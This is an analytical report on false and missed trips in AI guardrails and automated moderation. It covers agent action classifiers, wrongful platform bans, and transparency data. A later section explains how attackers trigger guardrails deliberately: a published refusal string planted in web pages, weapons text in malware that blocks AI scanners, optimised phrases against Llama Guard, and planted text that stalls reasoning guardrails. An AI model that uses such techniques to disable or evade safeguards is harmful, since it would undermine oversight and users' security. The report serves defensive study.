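| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
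| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between the two on these tasks. Codex's reviewer approved nearly everything, although it had caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions in OpenAI's own tests.

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding them appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A user might ask the agent to delete old files for a certain project, when the test's answer key allowed deleting only that user's own files. No reviewer could be sure of an unstated rule, though a cautious one could ask. These miss rates therefore don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from a different mix of actions. They do suggest that the classifier is weakest on vague requests,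 which are common in real use.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying which files, jobs or branches the agent could change, and had the same reviewers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to two, and its wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The added sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas requiring two stages to agree had reduced one and increased the other. When the three agents redid the full tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

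Once the rules were clear, seeing command results helped models catch violations. When the researchers ran the same test on nine models, the models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations if they saw only the commands, and 4% if they also saw the results of earlier commands. A command that cancels job "abc123" doesn't show who owns the job. Anthropic's decision to hide command results therefore protects against hostile text but makes some honest mistakes nearly impossible to catch.

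The researchers replaced Claude Code's reviewing model with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, but this didn't solve the problem. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but the new model had refused to answer every time it reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134, so an operator who looked only at the misses would have overestimated how well the replacement worked.

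These counts are small, and the verdicts vary. Claude Code's usual classifier judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that proposes the same command twice may therefore get different verdicts.

### When the guardrail blocked a clean-up

Outside researchers have got harmful actions past the classifier. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) describes tests by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which the classifier allowed an action that started a malicious program. In a few runs, the agent then noticed that the program was running and tried to stop it, but auto mode denied the command.

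The agent probably learned of the malicious program from the results of its commands, which auto mode's classifier doesn't read. From the user's messages and the commands alone, the attempt to stop the program may have looked unrequested and destructive. If so, the classifier's lack of access to those results contributed to both a missed trip and a false trip within minutes of each other.

Once a malicious program is running, each denied attempt to stop it gives it more time, and advice to find a safer way helps little if stopping the program is the safest option. The circuit breaker might bring in the user after three denials, but in an unattended run nobody would be there to respond.

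Anthropic could let the agent stop any program without review, but a hijacked agent could then switch off the user's security software. A narrower exception would cover only programs the agent had started during the session. Auto mode already makes a similar exception for some jobs, which the agent can delete if it created them earlier in the same session. Anthropic could also alert the user as soon as the agent reports a break-in, without waiting for three denials.

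Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in an isolated environment, with limited network access and no passwords within reach. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also advised isolation. Unlike the classifier, isolation limits what any command can reach, even if nobody has recognised the command as dangerous. However, it needs more upkeep, and a fully isolated agent can't update a live server.

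### OpenAI's four-day reviewer update

OpenAI changed the instructions for Codex's automatic reviewer in version 0.144.0 on July 9, 2026, and restored the old ones in version 0.144.2 on July 13, according to Vaughan in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*. Vaughan quotes OpenAI's release note, which describes the reversal as "rolling back a prompting regression", meaning that the new instructions had made the reviewer worse.

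Vaughan adds that the new reviewer misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and routine publishing of software packages as attacks. The quoted release note doesn't include these cases or the number of users affected, so the rollback is better supported than the details.

The reviewer used the same instructions for every user of the new version, so one mistake in them could lead to a common-cause failure across all those users. Running the reviewer twice would have offered little protection, because both runs would have used the same instructions.

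A test can catch a fault this obvious even though, as Vaughan argues, no set of tests can guarantee that a change to such instructions is an improvement. OpenAI could run each new version on a large sample of recorded actions that users had approved and compare its denials with the old version's. Trębacz and colleagues describe a test of this kind from March, in which the reviewer approved 99.1% of such actions. If ordinary uploads were as common in the sample as they are in programmers' work, a reviewer that blocked many of them would have scored visibly lower. Releasing the change to a few users first would also have limited the damage from any fault that the sample missed.

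## Automatic account bans and how often machines decide alone

OpenAI withdrew its faulty reviewer instructions for Codex after four days. The chat service Discord took at least a month in 2026 to notice that a fault in its image checks was banning people who had posted nothing wrong.

### How Discord banned people for harmless images

Discord compares the images people upload with known harmful material. It looks for similar images as well as exact copies, because otherwise someone could avoid detection by cropping a picture slightly. Discord hasn't published its method, but a simple version of the technique shrinks each image to eight by eight squares, then writes a 1 for every square brighter than average and a 0 for every other square. Two images match if their 64 digits differ in only a few places.

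Such a system will produce false matches. If fingerprints were random and the software allowed eight differences, two unrelated images would match about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. But if the software compared each upload with a million harmful images, about one harmless upload in 3,600 would match one of them. A service that handled ten million images a day would get about 2,800 false matches. Simple pictures such as grids may match more often, because shrinking them removes most of what sets them apart. People can also forge matches.

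Discord expected false matches and had a person review them. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the company's explanation of what went wrong:

| Event | Intended result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| An image resembles known harmful material | The software pauses the user's uploads | The software banned the account |
| A reviewer finds the image harmless | The software lifts the pause | The ban stayed in place |

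Discord's support team counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May until early July, plus 200 more over the weekend of July 4. The chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the first figure at about 8,000, so the total was roughly 8,200 to 8,400. Vishnevskiy attributed only the last 200 bans to grid-like images, although many reports blamed chessboards and screenshots of the game Minecraft for all the bans. The earlier bans involved "other benign images". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists spreadsheets among the pictures that set off the system. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) writes that one user reported a permanent ban for alleged child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot.

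Discord said that a staff member always reviews flagged content "before any action is taken", but even in the intended design, the software pauses uploads before the review. That design was still sensible, because one signal could trigger only a mild action that was easy to undo, and a ban needed a person's agreement. Reviewers looked at the images and cleared the accounts, but because of the bug, their decisions had no effect on the bans. One false match was therefore enough to ban someone, although the system had two checks.

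### Why the fault lasted for weeks

Discord said it "should have caught this sooner" but didn't explain why it hadn't. Its figures suggest one reason. The 8,200 bans average between 130 and 240 a day, depending on when in May they began, while the weekend that drew attention had only about 100 a day. The number of bans hadn't risen, but the users banned that weekend had all posted grids, so they could compare their experiences and see that something was wrong. People banned earlier had posted less obviously similar pictures, and each may have taken the ban for an isolated mistake.

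Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, so the fault affected roughly one user in 24,000. Complaints that rare are easy to miss among all the others. Someone accused of posting child abuse images may also be reluctant to complain in public.

Users also spotted the pattern behind an earlier wave of Discord bans. TechIssuesToday, a technology news site, reported that users had lost their accounts over supposed child-safety violations, apparently because of an image announcing a new costume in the game Marvel Rivals. Discord restored the accounts of those who explained the connection to support staff.

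Discord could have found the pattern in 2026 before its users did. Its reviewers had cleared thousands of accounts that were still banned. There should never be any such accounts, and a program could check for them every hour. Discord could also have tested the whole process by uploading a harmless image known to cause a match, having a reviewer clear it, and checking whether the account still worked. Industrial safety standards also assess the whole path from sensor to valve, because a correct decision is useless if it doesn't reach the part that acts on it.

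Discord says it has restored everyone. Windows Central notes that a community note attached to the company's post on X disputes this.

### Meta's bans and its automated appeals

Wrongful bans at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have gone on for longer, and their causes are less clear. OECD's *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry*, a machine-written summary of press coverage, reports that Instagram wrongly banned or suspended thousands of accounts. Dellinger describes waves of apparently unjustified bans on both services in 2025, which many users blamed on AI.

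More cases followed in 2026. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, describes the case of Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta marked the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't ask for another review.

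The Next Web describes the appeal as automated, but Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published the same month, lists "the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks that people still do. Both could be true if software handled a first appeal and a person handled a second, but Meta offered Hanson no second appeal. A person may also have decided her appeal without her knowing, but people outside the company can't check whether that happened.

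Meta's spokesman said the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. These cases are therefore poor evidence against the new system, but better evidence of how hard it is to get a ban reversed.

A lower error rate may not reduce wrongful bans if Meta also judges more cases. If staff make 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, the new tools would make 87, based on Meta's own figure of 13% fewer mistakes. But if the software is cheap enough for Meta to judge 20% more cases, the total would rise to 104. Meta is also the source of the claim that AI cut mistakes by more than 60% when looking for adult solicitation.

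On appeal, a reviewer's overall accuracy matters less than whether the reviewer repeats the first decision's mistakes. Suppose 100 wrongly banned users appeal. A person who gets 10% of cases wrong, independently of the software's mistakes, would restore about 90 of them. Software that gets 8.7% of cases wrong overall but repeats 80% of its own earlier mistakes would restore only 20, so its review would be a weak second signal.

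Some mistaken bans can't be corrected by looking only at the posts. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. If the hackers posted the material, any human or machine reviewer who looked only at the posts would have upheld the ban. Evidence of her innocence would be in the login records. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, but Meta restored her accounts only after the New York Times intervened.

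EFF, a digital-rights group, recommends that human moderators decide appeals and that users be able to supply context. Rodney's case suggests that supplying context may matter as much as having a human decide.

Some users in the EU can take a dispute over a suspended account to an outside body, Appeals Centre Europe, which began accepting these cases in June 2025. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it had received more than 14,000 requests by March 2026. Over 5,000 fell within its remit, which excludes hacked accounts and child abuse material. To judge a case, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms rarely sent it. As a result, the centre had examined the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it overturned 35% of those bans.

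If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can rule in the user's favour by default. But its decisions aren't binding, so a user can win and stay banned. As at Discord, there is a second check, but it doesn't control the action.

### What share of decisions do machines make alone?

The best public record of how often machines decide alone comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms to file a short statement in a public database each time they restrict a post or an account, and to indicate how far they automated the decision. In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reported 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, with 43% of decisions fully automated.

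That average is a poor guide to social media or account bans. Maynard explains in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a blog post about building a dashboard for the database, that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost entirely about product listings. The 43% therefore mostly reflects how one shopping service handles its listings.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed for the second half of 2025. They compared these with the summary reports that each platform must also publish.

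| Platform | Statements | Automation marked in the database | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Its own report gives a similar picture |
| Facebook and Instagram | 237 million | None fully automated | Meta's own reports describe extensive automation |
| Pinterest | 169 million | None fully automated, 99% partly | Its own report gives a very high share of full automation |
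| X | 0.2 million | Almost none | Nearly all decisions came on the day of the post |

TikTok's entries imply about 154 million decisions in six months with no person involved, or nearly ten a second. These decisions make up 24% of all the statements from the eight platforms. If Meta had marked half of its statements as fully automated, the overall fully automated share would have been 19 percentage points higher. Any such share therefore depends heavily on how companies fill in the form.

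Trujillo and colleagues can't tell why the two records don't match, but they suspect that companies interpret the categories differently. For example, when software removes a copy of an image that a person classified years ago, one company might call the decision fully automated and another partly automated. X's entries are harder to explain this way. The researchers consider it implausible that X handled almost everything by hand on the day it appeared.

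Account bans are harder still to isolate. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide to the database, lists one field for suspending or closing an account and another for automation. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that the automation field distinguishes full automation, partial automation and human decisions. Someone could therefore count fully automated bans, and according to Maynard, the Commission's daily totals keep the two fields together. But his dashboard shows restrictions and automation separately, and the database's front page gives only the overall 43%. The count would also have to allow for decisions that both remove a post and close the account, because these appear under both kinds of restriction.

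The nearest figure comes from Trujillo and colleagues' study. About 75% of Facebook's statements and 86% of Instagram's concern accounts, a total of roughly 184 million in six months, or a million a day. Meta marked none of them as fully automated. Many probably concern fake accounts, and the account label doesn't show whether Meta closed the account or only restricted it. Even so, it is hard to believe that people played a meaningful part in a million decisions a day, especially since Meta's own reports describe extensive automation.

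### How accurate the platforms say they are

The European Commission also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. These are some of the figures that the companies gave for the second half of 2025, as Trujillo and colleagues collected them:

| Platform | Accuracy | Share of trips that were right | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
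| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, except ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

A small error rate still affects many people at this scale. If 2.4% of TikTok's fully automated decisions were wrong, as the table suggests, TikTok made about 3.7 million mistakes in six months. Most were presumably removed videos rather than closed accounts, but the published rates don't separate the two.

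YouTube's row shows why accuracy is a poor measure. If its three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of the posts broke the rules, and the software found roughly one in every 670 of those violations. A filter that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate, because it would have been right about every harmless post. YouTube reported catching 99.96% of violations in ads, so it may have measured posts and ads differently. Trujillo and colleagues say the contrast raises questions about how to interpret the figures.

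Error rates may also differ between languages. The EU asks for separate figures for each of its 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram supplied all 24. Those languages don't include Arabic. According to EFF, documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen showed that Meta's detectors for terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

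Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it reversed. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for July to December 2025. For the next six months, it reported 11.4 million, almost eight times as many.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
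| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

The periods may not be fully comparable. In its notes to the figures for 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic mentions only violations of its usage policy. In later notes, it adds violations of the terms of service and accounts from unsupported countries. Some of the growth may therefore come from a wider definition.

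None of the last two columns is an error rate. In the second half of 2025, about 96% of banned users didn't appeal. Many were probably spammers who knew why they had lost their accounts, but others may have been innocent people who opened a new account or gave up. Anthropic may also have rejected some appeals that it should have granted. If W is the number of wrongful bans, a the share of those users who appeal and s the share of their appeals that succeed, then

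reversals = W × a × s.

If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, the 1,700 reversals would account for all wrongful bans, or 0.12% of total bans. If only one in ten had appealed and half of those had won, there would have been 34,000 wrongful bans, or 2.3%. The published counts fit both cases equally well. Both estimates assume that Anthropic never restores an account that deserved the ban.

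Timing also complicates the comparison, because someone banned in December may appeal in January. A company can also restore accounts without an appeal, as Discord did with its 8,000, so the count of successful appeals may miss the company's largest mistakes.

Reversal rates also depend on how the appeals body handles missing evidence. Appeals Centre Europe decided against the platform in 88% of its cases, which included disputes about posts as well as accounts. But most of those decisions were defaults, made without seeing the content. When it did see the content, it decided against the platform in 59% of cases.

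The sharp rise in Anthropic's reversals in 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Its detectors may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more generous, or one faulty rule may have caused thousands of bans that the company then reversed together. To distinguish these, Anthropic could have people investigate a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If 20 out of 1,000 were wrong, the error rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%, or roughly 130,000 to 330,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. A sample of that size would require far fewer reviews than the 398,000 appeals the company received.

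Anthropic's counts also don't separate automatic bans from those a person approved. In the first half of 2026, the company banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Spending two minutes reviewing each one would take about 260 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. It seems more likely that software made most of these decisions alone, though a company could hire that many reviewers.

### Why "fully automated" doesn't mean "one signal"

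A fully automated ban can still depend on several signals. For instance, a company's software might close an account only if a classifier flags the messages, the payment card is stolen and the logins come from a known criminal network. Human review doesn't guarantee a second signal either. At Discord, a person reviewed the cases, but one false match still decided the outcome.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company can run several classifiers on a conversation at once and separately compares uploaded images with known child abuse material. But each classifier looks for a particular kind of harm, so the others may not provide a second check when one raises a false alarm. The report doesn't state how many classifiers must agree before the company bans someone, so the number of detectors is little guide to whether one signal is enough for a ban.

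Companies rarely break down their actions by detector, but Anthropic does so for child safety. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. Image matching led to 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown images led to 2,018. The figures count reports, not bans, and don't show how many reports were supported by a second piece of evidence.

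None of these public records shows how many signals each ban was based on, or how many wrongly banned people never appealed. The form that platforms fill in for the EU database couldn't provide the number of signals. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) checked the form against ten questions that a good record of a decision should answer, and found no field for what the restriction depends on or for whether someone could reach the same decision again from the record.

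A company that keeps its detectors' outputs could count how many of its bans rested on a single signal. For each ban, it would remove one output at a time and run the decision again. If removing one output was enough to undo the ban, the ban had rested on that signal. The count would be too low, because a ban caused by a mistake that two detectors share would remain if only one of their outputs was removed.

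## Triggering a guardrail on purpose

Most of the false trips described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause one by planting guardrail-triggering text or images where someone else's software will process them. Until May 2026, anyone could do this to Anthropic's Claude models with one line of text that the company had published for developers.

### The test string

When an app displays Claude's answer as the model writes it, a classifier may stop the answer partway through. According to an early version of Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, the app then received a code meaning "refusal" but no message for the user. The app had to handle the unfinished text, explain what had happened and reset the conversation. To test this with a real refusal, developers would have had to write a request that broke Anthropic's rules, and a classifier might react differently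 to the same request after an update. Anthropic therefore gave them a long string of letters and digits that triggered a refusal every time.

Antivirus companies use a similar test, the EICAR file, which contains 68 harmless characters that their programs detect as if they were a virus. The characters must come at the start of the file, with nothing after them except a little blank space, so a program that follows EICAR's rules won't react if someone pastes them into a long document. Claude's string had no such limit, and a model receives the user's request and any web pages, files or logs as one long text. A stranger who wrote the string into a web page could therefore stop the session of anyone whose software read that page.

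The refusals continued as long as the string stayed in the conversation. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the app resends the whole conversation, including the string, with each new message. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the part that caused the refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that if an app stored its conversations, one such entry could block all later requests until an operator stepped in.

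Some people used the string to keep Claude away. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a blog to reduce spam written by language models. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only when the page marked it as computer code. Claude also often read an older stored copy of a page, so the change took time to take effect.

clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, a post signed by an AI agent built on Claude, describes how someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". The agent fetched this page on a schedule, and each time its session ended without an error message. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, so the agent's own behaviour seemed to be the problem. Removing its Wikipedia task didn't help, probably because the string was still in the saved context. It took twelve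 hours to find the cause. The operator then cleared the context and added code that replaces the string before the model reads it.

Frichette also lists a piece of malware that used the string but gives no details. He reports that Anthropic disabled the string in May 2026. Later versions of the guide, such as Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, omit the string.

### Malware that stops its own inspection

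Attackers don't need a special string to trigger a guardrail if they can use a subject that it is supposed to block. Many programming teams have a language model inspect software packages before installing them. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) described a malicious package that began with text about classified weapons documents. According to the description quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), the text was in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. Its only purpose was to affect a model reading the file.

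Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setup tested, and Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal.

A refusal here is a false trip, because analysing malware to protect a computer is legitimate. It is also a missed trip if the scanner treats the lack of an answer as "nothing found" and lets the package through. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* points out that the test string poses the same danger, because a document containing it could stop its own automated audit and the record might look like a normal finish. Olejnik recommends marking such an audit as incomplete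 and retrying by another method.

Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported another attempt in August. The security company ESET had found a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. ESET doesn't say whether the request stopped any scanner.

The evidence on how well such text works is mixed. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI scanners. The best techniques helped the attacker in about 35% of test runs, but this isn't a refusal rate, because some of the text tries to persuade the model that the file is safe. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised planted text, including text about weapons, as irrelevant or as an attack in all seven tests.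 Cohen attributes the refusals to a guardrail outside the model, so the results may differ because the two tests involved different guardrails.

### Making a classifier reject harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024, revised 2025) showed in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that attackers could find short phrases that made safety classifiers reject almost anything. In their main scenario, the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can change the template that a user's app adds to each request, perhaps through a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a bad template. The classifier then judges every request with the attacker's phrase attached.

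The researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's freely available safety classifier, as well as the chatbot Vicuna and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They took harmless requests from public collections of general questions, programming tasks and exam problems. An automatic search started from an openly harmful phrase and looked for shorter, less obvious ones that still caused a refusal. Llama Guard 3 blocked 97.4% of harmless requests when phrases averaging 30 characters were added to them. It was easier to trigger than the first Llama Guard. Short requests were more vulnerable than long ones.

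Attackers without a copy of the classifier were less successful. They could still get about 85% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3 when the phrase came at the start or end, but no more than 16% on GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences, one that randomly alters the text before the classifier reads it and one that adds a protective phrase. These reduced the attack's success rate to about 40% at best. With the defences in place and no attack, the classifiers caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, so the defences did about as much damage as the attack.

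This attack is less worrying than one that works through a public web page, because the attacker must be able to edit files on the user's computer. An attacker with that access could break the app instead, although Zhang and colleagues answer that false refusals are harder to notice.

Newer classifiers vary in how easily suspicious words set them off. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The classifier Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%, and the paper's own classifier flagged none. Nobody had optimised these prompts to cause refusals, so a deliberate attack might trigger far more false flags. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) attributes false refusals to defences that react to particular words, topics and positions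 in the text rather than to the writer's intent.

### Planted text in documents and web pages

Later attacks require less access. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that look up documents before answering a question. They planted texts that each contained a forbidden request and that the system would retrieve for particular questions. With one planted text per question, GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of the targeted questions in one collection and about 25% in two others, although each collection held millions of documents. The models they tested are now old.

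Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked guardrails that reason about each action before an agent takes it. Their planted text imitated a safety checklist and made the agent wait while the guardrail wrote a very long analysis, rather than causing a refusal. In ten shopping tasks, the average check time rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds.

The researchers then gave each check a limit of 30 seconds, but the attacker caused errors whether the operator set the software to allow or block actions whose checks ran out of time. When it allowed them, the agent submitted a payment after ten unfinished checks. When it blocked them, it stopped 34 out of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks instead of the five it had managed without an attack.

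The attack can also delay other users of the same guardrail. In one test, a single poisoned agent occupied a shared guardrail for more than 12 minutes, and other agents had to wait about two minutes each. Zhou and colleagues write that more capable guardrails can reason for even longer, but not all of their results support this. The same text slowed GPT-4o-mini 27.6-fold but slowed DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, only 6.9-fold.

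### Forged image matches

Discord's false matches between image fingerprints were accidental, but people can also cause them deliberately. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare photos with known child abuse material before iPhones uploaded them to its servers. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting software from Apple's devices and produced unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) later showed how to alter a picture so that it matches a chosen fingerprint. An attacker could send someone such pictures to try to get the recipient banned from the service.

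Apple's design required about 30 matches before it would act on an account. This threshold protects well against accidental matches, but someone who can forge one match can forge 30. Apple also planned to check each match with a second fingerprint, kept secret on its servers, and then have a person look at the pictures. These checks protect better against forgery because the attacker can't test a forged match against the secret fingerprint, and a person can see that the picture is harmless. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

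### Why the voting arithmetic no longer applies

The 0.03% false trip rate calculated earlier for 2-out-of-3 voting assumes that errors are random and independent. An attacker can search for a text that trips at least two of the classifiers, then reuse it. The false trip rate for that text may be close to 100%, even if such texts are rare.

An attacker may not even need to study every classifier. Zhang and colleagues took phrases designed for Llama Guard 3 and tried them on other models:

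| Model | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, the original target | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
| Vicuna | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% |

Suppose a guardrail follows the majority of the three Llama Guard versions. If each version responds independently to a given request, the phrases would trip the guardrail about 75% of the time, even though the attacker had studied only one version. If the guardrail instead tripped only when both Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o flagged a request, the rate would be at most 0.7%. Using different detectors therefore helps a great deal against an attacker who knows only one of them, but less against one who can test phrases on both. Requiring agreement also makes the guardrail more likely to miss requests that should trip it.

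Several checks that read the same text can fail together, even if each has a different task. Zhou and colleagues tested ShieldAgent, which runs three separate checks on each action, all using the same description of the screen. One planted text reached all three checks and raised the total time from 12 seconds to 179. To get this result, the researchers also had to force the model to keep writing past the point where it normally stops.

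### Limiting what planted text can do

Anthropic could have made the test string safer by checking where it came from. In a forum discussion of Aphyr's post, also titled *Blocking Claude*, a commenter suggested reacting to the string only when it appeared in a prompt, not in material fetched by tools. This would work for a test string because it has no other meaning. But a guardrail that ignored everything in fetched pages would miss real weapons instructions there, and Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads.

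The guardrail's response can still depend on where the text came from. If a web page triggers it, the software can discard the page, let the agent continue, and not count the flag against the user, who didn't write the page. clawtom suggests fetching pages in a separate process, so that a refusal there doesn't end the main session. Filtering out known triggers is simpler, but it works only for fixed strings. A common filter for planted instructions gave Zhou and colleagues' texts less than a 0.1% probability of being an attack.

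A second signal helps most if the attacker can't control it. The user's request and the agent's record of actions are useful because a stranger's web page can't rewrite them. With malware, the attacker writes the whole file but can't remove the harmful behaviour without defeating the malware's purpose. Cohen notes that the malicious package ran a program during installation, although it supposedly contained only type definitions, which don't need to run anything. Conventional scanners can detect this without a language model. ESET recommends using several models and human experts, and running further checks when a model gives no answer.

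Attackers gain less from triggering a guardrail when its action is mild and reversible. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends sending refused requests to another Claude model. Refusals now also include a category and an explanation. If the second model answers, planted text causes a delay instead of an outage, though it can still cost the user money because Anthropic charges for some of these refusals. For a malware scanner, the mild action is to hold the package until another check has finished, because letting it through would be hard to undo.

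Operators can also watch for sudden rises in trips. Anthropic warns in its guide that refusals arrive as successful responses, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss them. A monitor that counts refusals may still miss a small attack if it looks only at the total. Suppose agents read 100,000 pages an hour and a guardrail trips on 0.05% of them. That makes 50 trips an hour on average, but the count will often differ from that by seven or more, so five extra trips caused by one poisoned page wouldn't stand out.

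Counting trips separately for each page would reveal the problem. If 200 agents read the poisoned page, the expected number of trips is 0.1, so five would be very unlikely by chance. A page about toxicology might also cause five trips, so someone still has to look at the page before blaming an attacker.

This works only if the guardrail rarely trips on ordinary pages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors of planted instructions on harmless tool results from a set of agent tasks. One detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged none, but another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1%. At that rate, the guardrail would trip on a harmless page for about 60 of the 200 agents, and five more trips would go unnoticed.

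## European rules on decisions taken by machine alone

Facebook, Discord and Anthropic have users in the EU, where three laws limit how far a company can leave decisions about people to software. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Services Act governs online services such as social networks. Only the AI Act has a rule that resembles voting between channels, and that rule covers only technology that recognises people at a distance.

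### Two people to confirm one match

Suppose a football stadium is permitted to use face recognition to compare people at its gates with photographs of banned fans, and the software reports a match. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, bars the stadium from acting until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed the match.

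The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means picking a person out of a database by their face or another bodily feature, usually without their taking part. It does not cover software that only checks whether people are who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone.

A wide exception, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, removes the requirement for a second person to confirm a match in policing, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do some of its worst harm in these fields. Articles 5 and 26 still forbid police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match, but confirmation by one person may be enough.

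Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to these systems from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for biometrics and other stand-alone high-risk systems as December 2, 2027.

Two people who review the same match are likely to make the same mistakes, so they are not two independent signals. A face search returns the stored photograph that most resembles the person on camera, so its false matches tend to be lookalikes, which fool people too. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 false matches are so close that anyone would confirm them, and that each reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the other 900. One reviewer would confirm 145 false matches. Two reviewers would both confirm about 102, made up of the 100 lookalikes and about two of the others. If the two reviewers'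 errors were independent across all 1,000 matches, they would both confirm only about 21.

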